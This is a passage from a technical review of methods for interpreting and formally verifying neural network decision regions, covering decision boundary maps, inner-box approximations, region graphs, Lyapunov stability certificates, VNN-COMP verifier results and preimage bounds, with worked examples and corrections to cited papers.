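An island on a decision map is especially hard to interpret. According to *Constructing and Visualizing High-Quality Classifier Decision Boundary Maps* (Rodrigues, Espadoto and colleagues, 2019), the projection may have created it by misplacing points. If the island exists in the input space, the classifier may have correctly learned that some very similar inputs belong to different classes, or it may have misclassified them. The map alone doesn't show which of these happened. A simple first check is to run the classifier on the original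 data points in the island.

Shading each pixel by its estimated distance to the nearest boundary in the full input space adds useful information from outside the surface. Wang estimates this distance with DeepFool, a program that searches for a small change to the input that alters the network's answer. Some zones on his maps were close to a boundary throughout, even at their centres. The same technique would work on a planar slice.

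### Moving the surface

Wang, Dennig and colleagues (2026), in *LCIP*, ask how anyone can trust a map to show a classifier's behaviour when it covers so little of the input space. They let the user move the surface in input space that the map shows. One neural network learns to encode in 16 numbers what the projection loses about each input. A second network reconstructs the input from these numbers and its two map coordinates.

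The program interpolates the 16 numbers for an empty pixel from nearby data points. The user can then choose a place on the map and a target image, and use a slider to pull the surface there towards the target. Nearby pixels move too, while distant ones hardly change.

This lets the user explore inputs that a fixed map would never reach, but the user still sees only one surface at a time. The second network receives 18 numbers in total, so the inputs it can produce form a set with at most 18 dimensions, however the user moves the slider. An isolated error outside that set would stay hidden.

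Duch (2018), in *Coloring black boxes*, writes that a faithful picture of what a network does in a high-dimensional space is impossible, and plots the network's outputs instead. In one example, a network identifies three types of wine from 13 measurements, and each wine appears as a point in a figure with one corner for each type. Duch adds a little noise to all 13 measurements and watches how the points move. Two networks that each made one training error confused different types of wine under noise. Adding noise explores all the directions around the data, not just the two in a slice, but it doesn't show the shape of any region.

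### Whether people read the pictures correctly

No published user study seems to have tested whether people draw correct conclusions from decision boundary maps. For both these maps and planar slices, the conclusions described so far come from researchers interpreting their own pictures.

The closest evidence concerns saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classifier's answer. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reports an online experiment in which the maps helped participants learn some specific things about the network. But a saliency map explains the answer for one image, whereas someone reading a slice has to judge what it implies about inputs it doesn't contain. I wouldn't assume that success with saliency maps carries over to slices.

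Wang's pyrite study shows that specialists can get sensible results from a map. Samples from a Chinese gold deposit fell mainly in the map's zone for one type of deposit, which agreed with what other researchers had concluded by dating a different mineral. But this is a single case, with no comparison group working without the map, and Wang writes that users still find it challenging to make decisions with such maps.

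Experts can also read too much into a region's geometry. Two examples are the conclusions that Melnik and Pollack's vowel region was only slightly concave and that the "ship" region was star-shaped.

A good experiment would use small networks whose full regions the researchers have already computed. Participants would see a few slices and say whether two patches belong to one region, whether a region is convex, and how the network classifies a given input outside those slices. Often the correct answer would be that the slices don't contain enough information to tell, so the experiment could measure how often people give a definite answer anyway.

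## Inner boxes, linear rules and graphs of regions

We can describe a high-dimensional region with limits, formulas or a graph instead of drawing it. Some of these descriptions give guarantees that a picture can't. For example, every input within the limits of an inner box lies in the region, whereas an outer box only rules out inputs beyond its limits.

### Finding the largest inner box

Logemann and Veith put the largest possible inner box into each linear region of a network. They use a method by Torrisi, Bemporad and Filippi (2003), in *Inner and Outer Approximations of Polytopes Using Boxes*, which works for any bounded convex region with a description Ax ≤ b. Let the vector x be the corner of the box where every input is at its lower limit, and let y hold the lengths of the sides. The method maximises

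ln y₁ + ln y₂ + … + ln y_d

subject to

Ax + A⁺y ≤ b

where A⁺ is the matrix A with its negative entries replaced by zeros.

The constraint guarantees that the whole box lies in the region. Each row a of the matrix gives an inequality a·z ≤ b that holds for every point z of the region. Within the box, a·z is largest at the corner where each input with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and each input with a negative coefficient is at its lower limit. The value at that corner is a·x + a⁺·y. If the corner satisfies the inequality, so does every other point of the box, so one check per inequality is enough, even though a box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners.

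Logemann and Veith illustrate the method with a region that has two inputs and four inequalities:

- −x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 10
- x₁ − 3x₂ ≤ 10
- −2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 10
- 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 10

The largest inner box runs from −4 to 4 on the first axis and from −2 to 2 on the second. The left side of the first inequality is largest at the corner (−4, 2), where it equals 4 + 6 = 10, which is the limit. The other three inequalities also reach their limits at one corner each, so the box touches all four sides of the region.

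The box has an area of 8 × 4 = 32. The region is a parallelogram with corners (20/7, 30/7), (−40/7, 10/7), (−20/7, −30/7) and (40/7, −10/7), so its area is 400/7, or about 57.1. The box therefore fills 56% of it. Logemann and Veith give the area as 53.88 and the share as 59.4%, but these values don't match the inequalities and box in their figure. Their area is 55% of the area of the parallelogram's outer box, so they may have estimated it from random points in that box.

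The optimisation is a convex program, though they call it a linear one. Its objective, the sum of the logarithms of the side lengths, is not linear, but it is concave, so any local maximum is also global. The documentation of wmpy, a Python library, correctly describes the task as a convex problem with two variables per input. For convex regions with curved sides, *Largest Volume Inscribed Rectangles in Convex Sets Defined by Finite Number* gives an algorithm that also works in higher dimensions.

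The problem becomes linear if we fix the proportions of the box and maximise only its size. In the example, the largest square has sides of length 5 and an area of 25, which is about a fifth less than the area of the largest rectangle.

A flat region has no inner box with positive sides. To detect such regions, Logemann and Veith first solve a linear program to find the largest amount by which we can tighten every inequality and still have an input that satisfies them all. If this amount is positive, the region has an interior. If it is zero, the region is flat, and if it is negative, the region is empty.

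### How much of the region the box covers

Inner boxes get looser as the number of inputs d grows, just as outer boxes do. The largest box inside a ball of radius 1 is a cube with sides of length 2/√d. In the earlier extension of the triangle to d inputs, the largest box has sides of length 1/d.

| Inputs | Share of the ball covered | Share of the extended triangle covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 50% |
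| 3 | 37% | 22% |
| 4 | 20% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.40% | 0.036% |

With ten inputs, the ball has a volume of 2.55, while its inner box has a volume of about 0.01 and its outer box a volume of 1,024. The two boxes therefore give only loose bounds on the ball's volume. The limits of the inner box are still a reliable rule, but the rule applies to very few of the region's inputs.

We can cover more of the region by filling the gaps with further boxes, as Torrisi and colleagues do. In the parallelogram, the first box leaves four triangles, and the largest box in each fills half of it. These five boxes together cover 78% of the region. Another round of filling brings the total to 17 boxes, which cover 89%. Logemann and Veith consider this option but worry that several boxes per region would make the overview harder to read.

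Another limitation for describing decision regions is that the method needs a convex region. We therefore have to apply it to each linear region separately, and no box can extend from one linear region into the next. For example, the hexagon from the ReLU version of the triangle network consists of parts of seven linear regions. The largest inner box in any of these parts has an area of 1, but the whole hexagon has room for a box with an area of 2.25, from −0.5 to 1 on both axes. Here we could use the hexagon's own six inequalities instead, but a non-convex decision region has no such list of inequalities.

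### A graph of neighbouring regions

Logemann and Veith use a neighbourhood graph to record which linear regions touch and how the network's behaviour changes between them, information that a list of boxes lacks. Each node stands for one region and stores its inequalities, inner and outer boxes, volume and affine function. An edge joins two nodes if their regions touch, which a linear program can check for any number of inputs.

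This test also joins regions that share only a corner. The triangle network has seven regions with nine shared sides, but its neighbourhood graph would have 15 edges, because four regions meet at each corner of the triangle and the test joins every pair of them. With ten inputs, a typical corner belongs to 1,024 regions. A graph with edges only for shared facets would be much sparser and easier to read.

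Each edge has a weight that measures how much the affine function changes between the two regions it connects. The weight is 1 − |cos α|, where α is the angle between the vectors of the two functions' coefficients and constants. Logemann and Veith use these weights to look for sudden changes in a controller's behaviour. A ReLU network's output never jumps at a border, but its slope can change there, so the controller may suddenly respond much more strongly to the same change in an input.

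The weight is 0 for some of the sharpest changes in slope. If a controller's output is x on one side of a border and 100x on the other, the slope grows a hundredfold, but the weight is 0 because the two slope vectors point in the same direction. If the output changes from −x to x, the vectors point in opposite directions, but the weight is again 0 because of the absolute value. The length of the difference between the two slope vectors would detect both changes.

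### The mountain car and the power grid

Logemann and Veith first tried the graph on a controller for a car that has to climb a mountain, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. The controller receives the car's position and velocity and sets the force on the car. Because it has only two inputs, they could also plot its output above the input plane and compare the plot with the graph.

The graph shows the car's route with edges that thicken each time the car moves between the regions they connect. The route begins in region 40 and passes through region 2, where the output is low, and region 26, where it changes steeply. It ends among the regions with high output, and the car reaches its goal in region 19, which is large. This route matches the plot, which is a useful check on the method, but the graph added little to what the plot already showed.

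The second controller, for the power grid, had too many inputs to plot. It set the active and reactive power of a solar installation to keep the voltages at ten points (buses) close to their nominal value. It had only two linear regions, so its neighbourhood graph had two nodes. Because one region contained almost all the simulated data, two affine functions, one for each output, describe nearly everything the controller did in the simulation.

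The coefficients of these functions were more informative than the graph. For reactive power, the largest coefficient was 0.019, on the voltage at bus 5. Logemann and Veith say the solar installation is on this bus and conclude that the controller learned to identify its own bus, as a well-known simple controller does by design.

This is weak evidence. Buses 2 and 11 both had coefficients almost as large, at 0.018. The ten voltages also rose and fell together, so training could have produced quite different coefficients with almost the same result. One of the paper's plots labels the installation as on bus 4, which had a coefficient of −0.010. If that label is right and uses the same numbering, the controller did not give its own bus the largest coefficient.

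The controller also did very little. Over the plotted period of about a day and a half, its reactive power setting stayed between 0.735 and 0.743 megavars, and its active power setting varied by less than 0.02%. Unsurprisingly, such a controller needs only two linear regions, and a graph with two nodes hardly tests whether people can read such graphs. Logemann and Veith say the method still needs testing with larger input ranges and more inputs and outputs. They also leave open whether inner boxes give a useful overview in practice, since the boxes are much smaller than their regions.

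### Linking data points instead of regions

A neighbourhood graph requires a list of linear regions, which may be impossible to compute for a large network. *Decision Region Connectivity Analysis* (Melnik, 2002) avoids the need for this list by building a graph of data points. On their DIBA page, Melnik and Pollack recommend this method for applied use and say that it can analyse models with tens of thousands of parameters.

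Aupetit (2003), in *High-dimensional labeled data analysis with Gabriel graphs*, summarises how the method links points:

1. Take two data points to which the classifier gives the same answer.
2. Run the classifier on a series of points along the straight line between them.
3. Link the two data points if all the answers are the same.

In *Decomposition of Two-Dimensional Shapes by Graph-Theoretic Clustering*, Shapiro and Haralick (1979) used a similar rule to divide flat shapes into simple parts. They linked two corners of a shape if the line between them stayed inside the shape, then looked for clusters of linked corners.

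In a convex region, every pair of points has a link. Suppose we have three points in an L-shaped region, one near the end of each arm and one where the arms meet. The point where the arms meet has links to the other two, but the line between those two leaves the region. The graph therefore has two overlapping clusters, one for each arm, and the missing link shows that the region is not convex. Removing the part where the arms meet would leave a graph of two unconnected points.

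The number of times we run the classifier depends on the number of data points, not on the number of inputs. With 1,000 points in a class there are 499,500 pairs, so ten checks per pair take about five million runs, whether the network has four inputs or 150,000. More inputs only make each run slower, whereas if we cut along every axis, each added input multiplies the number of cells.

The rule uses only the classifier's outputs, so we can apply it to any type of classifier and compare the graphs. *Using graphs to analyze high-dimensional classifiers* (Melnik and Pollack, 2000) compares two types of classifier this way on real high-dimensional data.

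### What sampling gives up

A missing link proves that no convex region with a single answer contains both points, because the classifier gave a different answer somewhere on the line between them. A link is less certain, because the answer may change between two of the checked points.

Suppose a thin layer with a different answer separates two regions and takes up 1% of the line between two data points. Ten evenly spaced checks along that line have about a 10% chance of hitting the layer, so about 90% of such pairs get a false link. One false link is enough to make two separate regions look like one.

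For a ReLU network, we could avoid this by using Sotoudeh and Thakur's ExactLine, which computes the answer along the whole line. For a smooth network, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* points out that we can use a limit on how quickly the output can change to decide how finely to sample. For example, if the winning score leads by 0.4 at a sampled point and the lead can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the answer cannot change within 0.2 of that point. Enough overlapping intervals like this would prove a link, but the known limits are often far too cautious, so we might need very many points.

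Even with exact links, the graph would not be a complete description. If no data point lies where the arms of the L meet, the graph splits into two parts although the region is connected. A region without data points doesn't appear at all, so a graph of the training data for Melnik and Pollack's circle network would omit the network's stray regions.

The total number of links also doesn't show how evenly they are spread. In the study of ship images, most pairs of images were directly linked, but the least connected image had only 220 links. An analyst could look at the images with few links to see what sets them apart.

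Aupetit proposes a graph that requires no extra runs of a classifier. It links two data points if no other data point lies in the ball whose diameter is the line segment between them. Links between different classes show which classes border each other. For the Iris flowers, the graph had 68 links between versicolor and virginica, eight between setosa and versicolor, and none between setosa and virginica. The graph describes only the labelled data, so a network trained on the same flowers could have other regions between two linked points.

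### Convexity inside a network

Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, apply much the same test to the hidden layers of modern networks. They take pairs of inputs with the same predicted class and record a hidden layer's outputs for each input. They then place ten points on the line between the two outputs and run the rest of the network from each point. The score is the average share of points that get the pair's predicted class. They sample pairs instead of testing them all, and the time grows only in proportion to the number of values in the layer.

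They found approximately convex regions in networks for images, sound, text, human movement and medical images. Training a network further on a specific task generally made the regions more convex. After this training, networks also tended to recognise a larger share of the examples in classes whose regions had been more convex beforehand.

In any network with the usual output layer, the score for the last hidden layer has to be perfect, however badly the network performs. Linear inequalities in that layer's outputs determine the predicted class, so each class's region there is convex. Only the scores of earlier layers depend on what the network has learned. A convex region in a hidden layer can correspond to a non-convex one in the input space, because the layers before it bend straight lines.

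The average score is less strict than Melnik's linking rule. If, on every line, one point in ten has a different class, the score is 0.9 but no pair is linked. If one line in ten lies wholly outside the region except at its ends, the score is also 0.9, but nine pairs in ten are linked. Reporting the share of linked pairs alongside the average score would distinguish the two cases.

### The rule in force at one input

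To explain why a network gave a particular answer, we need only the linear region that contains the input. *Mechanistic Interpretability of ReLU Neural Networks Through Piecewise-Affine Mapping* (Barua, Ahmed and Begum, 2026) introduces a program for this called Re3. It runs the network once, records which units are on, and multiplies out the weights to get the affine function for that region. The coefficients show exactly how each input affects each class's score there.

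Popular methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate these effects by running the network on altered inputs, so their results can vary from one run to the next. Re3 gives the same results every time, and its rules reproduced every prediction in the experiments. Since the rules are algebraically the same as the network, the match confirms that the program works, but not that people find the rules useful.

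A deeper network can have so many rules that each covers very few cases. Barua and colleagues trained networks with hidden layers of 16, 8 and 4 units on 80% of each dataset and counted the linear regions that contained data.

| Dataset | Inputs | Regions with training data | Regions with test data | Test regions without training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 4 | 35 | 11 | 2 |
| Wheat seeds | 7 | 52 | 25 | 8 |
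| Phone motion sensors | 6 | 1,226 | 722 | 86 |
| Diabetes survey | 16 | 1,456 | 1,035 | 77 |
| Spam emails | 57 | 1,981 | 507 | 235 |

The spam network used 1,981 rules for about 3,680 training emails, on average fewer than two emails per rule. At least a quarter of the test emails fell under a rule that applied to no training email. With a single hidden layer of eight units, only six of 139 test regions contained no training data. A new rule is not necessarily wrong, and in the back-pain network most errors occurred in cells that contained training cases.

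A rule is also of limited use if we don't know how far it extends. For each unit, Barua and colleagues divide the size of its total by the length of its weight vector, and take the smallest result as the distance to the edge of the linear region. They report that with one hidden layer, 26.7% of the Iris test flowers could move half a standard deviation in any direction and stay under the same rule, compared with only 6.7% for three layers.

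The formula is correct for the first hidden layer. But in later layers, a unit's weights apply to the previous layer's outputs, so the formula gives a distance between those outputs, not between inputs. Suppose a first-layer unit computes 10x and a second-layer unit subtracts 5 from its output. At x = 1 the formula gives 1 for the first unit and 5 for the second, so the rule seems safe for any change smaller than 1. But the second unit switches off at x = 0.5. To get the right distance, we have to multiply the unit's weight vector through all the earlier layers before dividing by its length. Unless the program did this, the distances for the deeper networks are unreliable.

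Dethise and Canini, in *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, give each rule and the region where it holds. Their program finds every possible on/off pattern within a range of inputs the user chooses, so it also shows where the rule changes. They say it does not scale to large models such as image classifiers, and they intend it for small networks with inputs that people can interpret.

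They also rescale the coefficients, because a large coefficient matters little if its input hardly varies. In the toy loan network from earlier, the approval score falls by 1.7 for each year of age and rises by 1 for each $1,000 of income. If ages range from 20 to 70 and incomes from zero to $200,000, age can change the score by 85 and income by 200, so income matters more despite its smaller coefficient.

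### Grouping regions by activation pattern

When a network has too many linear regions to examine one by one, we can try to group those that behave alike. The polytope lens, a proposal for understanding what a network's hidden layers represent, does this by encoding each region's on/off pattern as a string of ones and zeros and grouping regions with similar strings. Two regions that share a facet typically differ in only one digit, so they usually compute similar functions.

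Similar strings don't guarantee this. In the triangle network, the patterns 111 and 011 differ in one digit, and the sum of the hidden outputs changes from 1 to x₁ + x₂. If we multiply the first unit's weights and bias by 100, the patterns and regions stay the same, but the slope changes 100 times as much at the border. A group of regions is therefore an approximate description even when each region in the group is exact.

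"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested three predictions. The first was that small groups of regions would have a single meaning. The paper clustered hidden outputs from InceptionV1, an image classifier, and GPT-2 small, an early language model. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering only the on/off patterns also worked, even though the patterns don't record how strongly each unit responds.

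But they found directions in the hidden layers that mostly had a single meaning across many regions. If directions keep their meaning this well, we may not need the regions to understand what the network represents. Similar inputs could also easily form clusters in any good network, whether or not the borders between linear regions matter. GPT-2 uses a smooth function in place of ReLU, so its patterns don't mark exact linear regions.

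Second, they expected more borders between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure the density of borders, they counted the digits that differed between two images' patterns and divided by the distance between the images' hidden outputs. The density was higher between classes by a small but statistically significant amount, and the difference became clearer in later layers.

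The third prediction was that the borders would show where a direction stops having its usual meaning. If so, scaling up an image's hidden outputs should have changed the predicted class where the borders were dense. But the borders were densest where the outputs were scaled close to zero, and the class often changed far from zero, where there were few borders, so counting borders did not reliably show where the class would change.

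## Checking a stated property on every region

A program can test a stated property on every region without anyone having to look at the regions. It returns either an input that violates the property or a proof that no such input exists. This works as well with eight input dimensions as with two, provided the program can list all the regions.

In *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025) give the general form of such a property, which is that the output satisfies a condition Q whenever the input satisfies a condition P. For controllers, P is often a hyper-rectangle that sets a range for each input, such as distance, angle or speed.

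### Why the corners are enough

Suppose we want to prove that the ReLU version of the triangle network answers 1 whenever both inputs are between 0 and 0.8. The network answers 1 when its output, 2 − s, is positive. This box of inputs contains parts of two linear regions. Inside the triangle the output is 1, and beyond the slanted edge it is 2 − x₁ − x₂. These two parts have six corners between them. The output is 0.4 at (0.8, 0.8) and 1 at the other five. Because the output is linear on each part, it is positive in the whole box.

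We don't need to check any other points, because every point x of a polytope is a weighted average of the vertices v₁, v₂ and so on. The weights λ₁, λ₂, … are at least 0 and add up to 1. An affine function f preserves such averages:

f(x) = λ₁f(v₁) + λ₂f(v₂) + …

If f is positive at every vertex, it is therefore positive at x. More generally, if the outputs at all the vertices lie in a convex set, the outputs at every point between the vertices lie in that set too. Sotoudeh and colleagues use this to check a property on infinitely many inputs with a finite number of runs of the network.

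If we extend the box to 1.2 on both axes, it includes the corner (1.2, 1.2), where the output is −0.4. This corner is a counterexample, and anyone can confirm it by running the network once.

### Three properties of ACAS Xu

In 2017, Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each network gives five scores, one per advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Two of the properties are:

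- If the intruder is far away and much slower than our aircraft, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit.
- If the intruder is straight ahead and moving towards us, the network does not advise "clear of conflict".

The first property limits a single score, so checking the corners of each region is enough. The second accepts any of the four turns, so the acceptable outputs do not form a convex set and checking the corners may not be enough. Flinkow and colleagues point out that such properties are typical of controllers, where engineers want to rule out unsafe actions without prescribing one action for every situation.

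For example, a region might have one input x between 0 and 1, with scores of 0.4 for "clear of conflict", x for "weak left" and 1 − x for "weak right". "Weak left" has the lowest score at x = 0 and "weak right" has the lowest at x = 1, so both corners satisfy the property. But "clear of conflict" has the lowest score when x is between 0.4 and 0.6.

We can find such violations by searching each region for an input where "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. This condition consists of four linear inequalities, so a linear program can find such an input or prove that the region has none.

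Monotonicity is even easier to check. A property might require that a score never falls as the distance increases. Within a linear region, this depends only on the sign of one coefficient. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of the competing programs found a counterexample to each of 50 monotonicity problems on ACAS Xu networks.

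### Hyperlyve's stability certificates

Yarbrough and colleagues built Hyperlyve to prove that a system, such as a pendulum with a neural network controller, settles at a resting state. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which plays the role of energy. If the resting state is the origin and the system's state x changes at the rate f(x), V has to meet three conditions within a chosen box:

1. V is 0 at the origin.
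2. V is positive everywhere else.
3. V does not increase as the system moves, so ∇V·f(x) ≤ 0, where ∇V is the vector of V's slopes.

There is no general recipe for finding such a function, so researchers train a neural network to be one. Training enforces the conditions only at sampled states. Hyperlyve trains a ReLU network as V, lists its linear regions and runs three tests:

1. Run the network at the origin and check that the output is 0.
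2. Run it at the vertices of each region and check that every output is positive, except at the origin.
3. Find the largest value of ∇V·f(x) in each region and check that it is negative.

The third test is the hard one, because f is usually not linear. ∇V is constant within a region, which helps because only f varies. Hyperlyve encloses the region in a box and computes a linear upper bound on ∇V·f(x). If that bound is not negative, the program tightens it using the inequalities that define the region, then halves the box and repeats the check.

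We can run the tests by hand on a system that Yarbrough and colleagues use as an example. Its two state variables change at the rates

- −x₁ + x₁x₂ for x₁
- −x₂ for x₂

Let the box run from −10 to 10 on both axes, and let V = |x₁| + |x₂|, which a ReLU network with four hidden units can compute. V has four linear regions, the quadrants, and it passes the first two tests. In the top right quadrant ∇V is (1, 1), so V changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ − x₂. The rate is 80 at (10, 10), so V increases there and the quadrant fails. The top left quadrant fails in the same way. In the two lower quadrants all three terms are negative, so both pass except at the origin.

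Yarbrough and colleagues show a trained candidate with eight hidden units for the same system and box. Ten of its 16 linear regions violated the second or third condition. Hyperlyve returns a counterexample from every failing region, adds these points to the training data, and retrains V until every region passes.

The origin has to be a vertex in any successful candidate. If it lay inside a linear region, V would be zero at the origin and, unless V was constant in that region, negative on one side of the origin. Hyperlyve therefore fixes the biases of the first hidden layer at zero, so all of that layer's hyperplanes pass through the origin.

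### How far the stability proofs reach

The table compares how long Hyperlyve and three other methods took to train and certify a function. The two-stage method relies on α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier. The epidemic models describe infections spreading between groups, with one state variable per group.

| System | State variables | Fossil | LyZNet | Two-stage method | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
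| Example system, box to ±10 | 2 | 11.6 s | 225 s | 410 s | 8.3 s |
| Pendulum with neural controller | 2 | 703 s | 318 s | 595 s | 11 s |
| Lorenz system | 3 | over 1 hour | 251 s | 425 s | 43 s |
| Robot arm with neural controller | 4 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | error | 3,194 s |
| Epidemic model | 4 | 3.1 s | over 1 hour | not run | 6.3 s |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 1 hour | not run | not run | 77 s |

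Hyperlyve was slower than Fossil on the epidemic models with three and four variables but faster in all the other comparisons. Its function for the ten-variable model had only 107 regions.

The methods prove different things. LyZNet and the two-stage method find a region of attraction, a set of starting states from which the system reaches the origin. Hyperlyve and Fossil check the conditions throughout a given box. Yarbrough and colleagues conclude that Hyperlyve typically certifies a much larger volume, and that the system is stable throughout the box.

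The second conclusion is too strong because, although V cannot increase while the state is in the box, the state may leave the box. In the example system, x₁ initially grows at a rate of 90 from the state (10, 10), so the state leaves immediately. x₁ climbs to about 8,100 before falling back. This system does return to the origin, but a certificate for the box doesn't prove that. To guarantee convergence, we need a set of states with V below some value c that lies wholly inside the box. The state can't leave such a set without V increasing. This set may be much smaller than the box, so its volume is the one to compare with the volumes of the other methods' regions of attraction.

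Hyperlyve also skips the third test within 10⁻⁶ of the origin, where rounding errors make it unreliable. Fossil leaves out points within about 10⁻⁴ of the origin, LyZNet within about 10⁻², and the two-stage method within about 0.1 after rescaling. A gap of 10⁻⁶ is harmless for most physical systems.

### How hard the stability check is

Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking the second condition and checking the third are both co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a counterexample that we can check quickly. Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest in co-NP, so a fast method for either check would also give a fast method for satisfiability.

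The only hard part of checking the second condition is finding the vertices. Once we have them, we only need to run the network once at each. The third condition can be hard to check even within a single region. If f is quadratic, we have to decide whether a quadratic function reaches zero anywhere in a polytope, which is NP-complete.

### Proving a property without listing regions

Most verifiers compute bounds on the output for a whole box of inputs, without listing the regions. If the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, the verifiers split the problem into smaller ones.

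The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for each value through the network. For the triangle network with inputs between 0 and 0.8, the first hidden unit's total, 1 − x₁ − x₂, lies between −0.6 and 1, so its output is at most 1. The other two outputs are at most 0.8 each, so the sum s of all three is at most 2.6. This bound neither proves nor disproves that s is below 2.

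The bound is loose because the three units can't all reach their maximums at the same input. The first peaks at (0, 0) and the others at (0.8, 0.8). If we cut the box into four equal squares, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.8 in each, which proves the property. Splitting the input region and bounding each part in this way is called branch and bound.

Linear bounds often make cutting unnecessary. If a ReLU unit's total z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, its output never exceeds the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l). For the first unit this line is (z + 0.6)/1.6, or 1 − 0.625(x₁ + x₂). Adding the other two outputs, x₁ and x₂, gives

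s ≤ 1 + 0.375(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1.6

This proves the property for the whole box at once, although the box spans two linear regions.

Programs such as α,β-CROWN compute linear bounds for large networks on graphics processors. They can split the problem by cutting the box or by treating an uncertain unit's on and off states as separate cases. In the worst case, a program has to split until no unit is uncertain, which amounts to listing the regions.

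### Results of VNN-COMP 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition between verifiers. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025, according to *Clip-and-Verify* by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, and it won again in July 2026. The table shows results for five of the 13 programs on the 3,373 problems in the main track.

| Program | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
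| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came a close second, and its developers built it in two months with an AI coding tool, Claude Code. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then computes linear bounds without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so splitting matters mainly for proofs.

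The ACAS Xu benchmark applies four of the ten properties to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three programs solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, PyRAT proved each of the first 46 problems in under three seconds.

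Bounding also works on networks with too many regions to list. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has about 150,000 inputs. But some smaller image classifiers remain difficult. Across six networks trained to make proofs easier, α,β-CROWN failed to settle 5% of 60,000 problems within 1,000 seconds each. On the worst of these networks, it failed to settle 14%.

A high number of reported proofs is not always good evidence of a program's quality. On a benchmark of vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while no other program reported more than 123. ACT may be better at these networks, but ten of its results on other benchmarks were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they can penalise a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. They hope eventually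 to require proofs that a separate program can check.

### When listing regions is faster

Yarbrough and colleagues tested whether listing the regions is worth the effort by using Hyperlyve, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck to verify the same trained Lyapunov functions.

| System | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 14.7 s | 6.9 s | 6.5 s |
| Lorenz system | 32.7 s | 8.4 s | 11.7 s |
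| Epidemic model, 5 variables | 139.7 s | over 1 hour | 3.2 s |
| Epidemic model, 7 to 10 variables | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 3.2–3.3 s |
| Robot arm | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 143.2 s |

A general verifier has to bound V and the system's motion together over the whole box, which makes its bounds loose. Hyperlyve only has to bound the motion, because V's slope is constant within each region. This advantage is greatest when V has few regions. Vibecheck was faster than Hyperlyve on the Lorenz function, which had over 10,000 regions.

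These networks suit Hyperlyve well because its own training procedure produced them and none had more than 48 hidden units. On a six-input VNN-COMP benchmark about the stability of neural controllers, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 problems, so stability proofs don't always require a list of regions.

Listing also helps when we want every failing region rather than one counterexample. For an early version of the Lorenz function, all three programs found a first counterexample in about two seconds. Hyperlyve found another 220 in the next nine seconds, which gave the training procedure many more counterexamples to use. For a late version of the robot arm's function, only one region failed. Hyperlyve found it in 13 seconds, while α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes and Vibecheck timed out.

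For checking one simple property, bounding is usually better. Hyperlyve took eight seconds just to list the regions of one ACAS Xu network, longer than PyRAT took for many complete proofs, although the two ran on different machines. But if engineers want to check a hundred properties of the same small network within the same bounds, they have to list its regions only once.

### Bounding the inputs that lead to an answer

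A verifier checks whether a property holds, but a user may want to know which inputs satisfy it. The set of all inputs that lead to a given set of outputs is called the preimage. The preimage of a classifier's answer consists of all the decision regions with that answer. As *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* notes, computing the preimage exactly is #P-hard, so recent methods bound it with an inner and an outer approximation.

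*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) uses linear bounds on a network's output to approximate a preimage from inside and outside. Suppose a network gives a certain answer wherever its output is positive, so the preimage is the set of inputs with positive output. The inputs where a linear lower bound is positive form a polytope inside the preimage, because the output must be positive there too. The inputs where a linear upper bound is positive form a polytope that contains the whole preimage.

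For the triangle network with both inputs between 0 and 1.5, the straight-line bound gives s ≤ 1 + ⅔(x₁ + x₂), so the network always answers 1 where x₁ + x₂ is below 1.5. This inner approximation covers 64% of the preimage. Because s is also at least x₁ + x₂, the network can't answer 1 where x₁ + x₂ is 2 or more. The true limit is 2, so this outer approximation is exact. If we cut the box in half at x₁ = 0.75 and repeat the calculation, the two inner polytopes together cover 91% of the preimage.

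Unlike boxes, these polytopes can have slanted sides, which helps when the decision boundary is not parallel to an axis. The inner polytopes are guaranteed to contain no wrong inputs, but Marzari and colleagues point out that such methods have no theoretical guarantee of how much of the preimage they cover. The methods have to estimate coverage by sampling while they run.

*Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) gives a related result for a network that approximates a known function. If the two never differ by more than 0.1, the inputs where the network's output is at most 5 include every input where the function is at most 4.9 and none where it is above 5.1. An engineer who knows a limit on the approximation error can therefore enclose the correct region without computing it exactly.

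### What a proof leaves open

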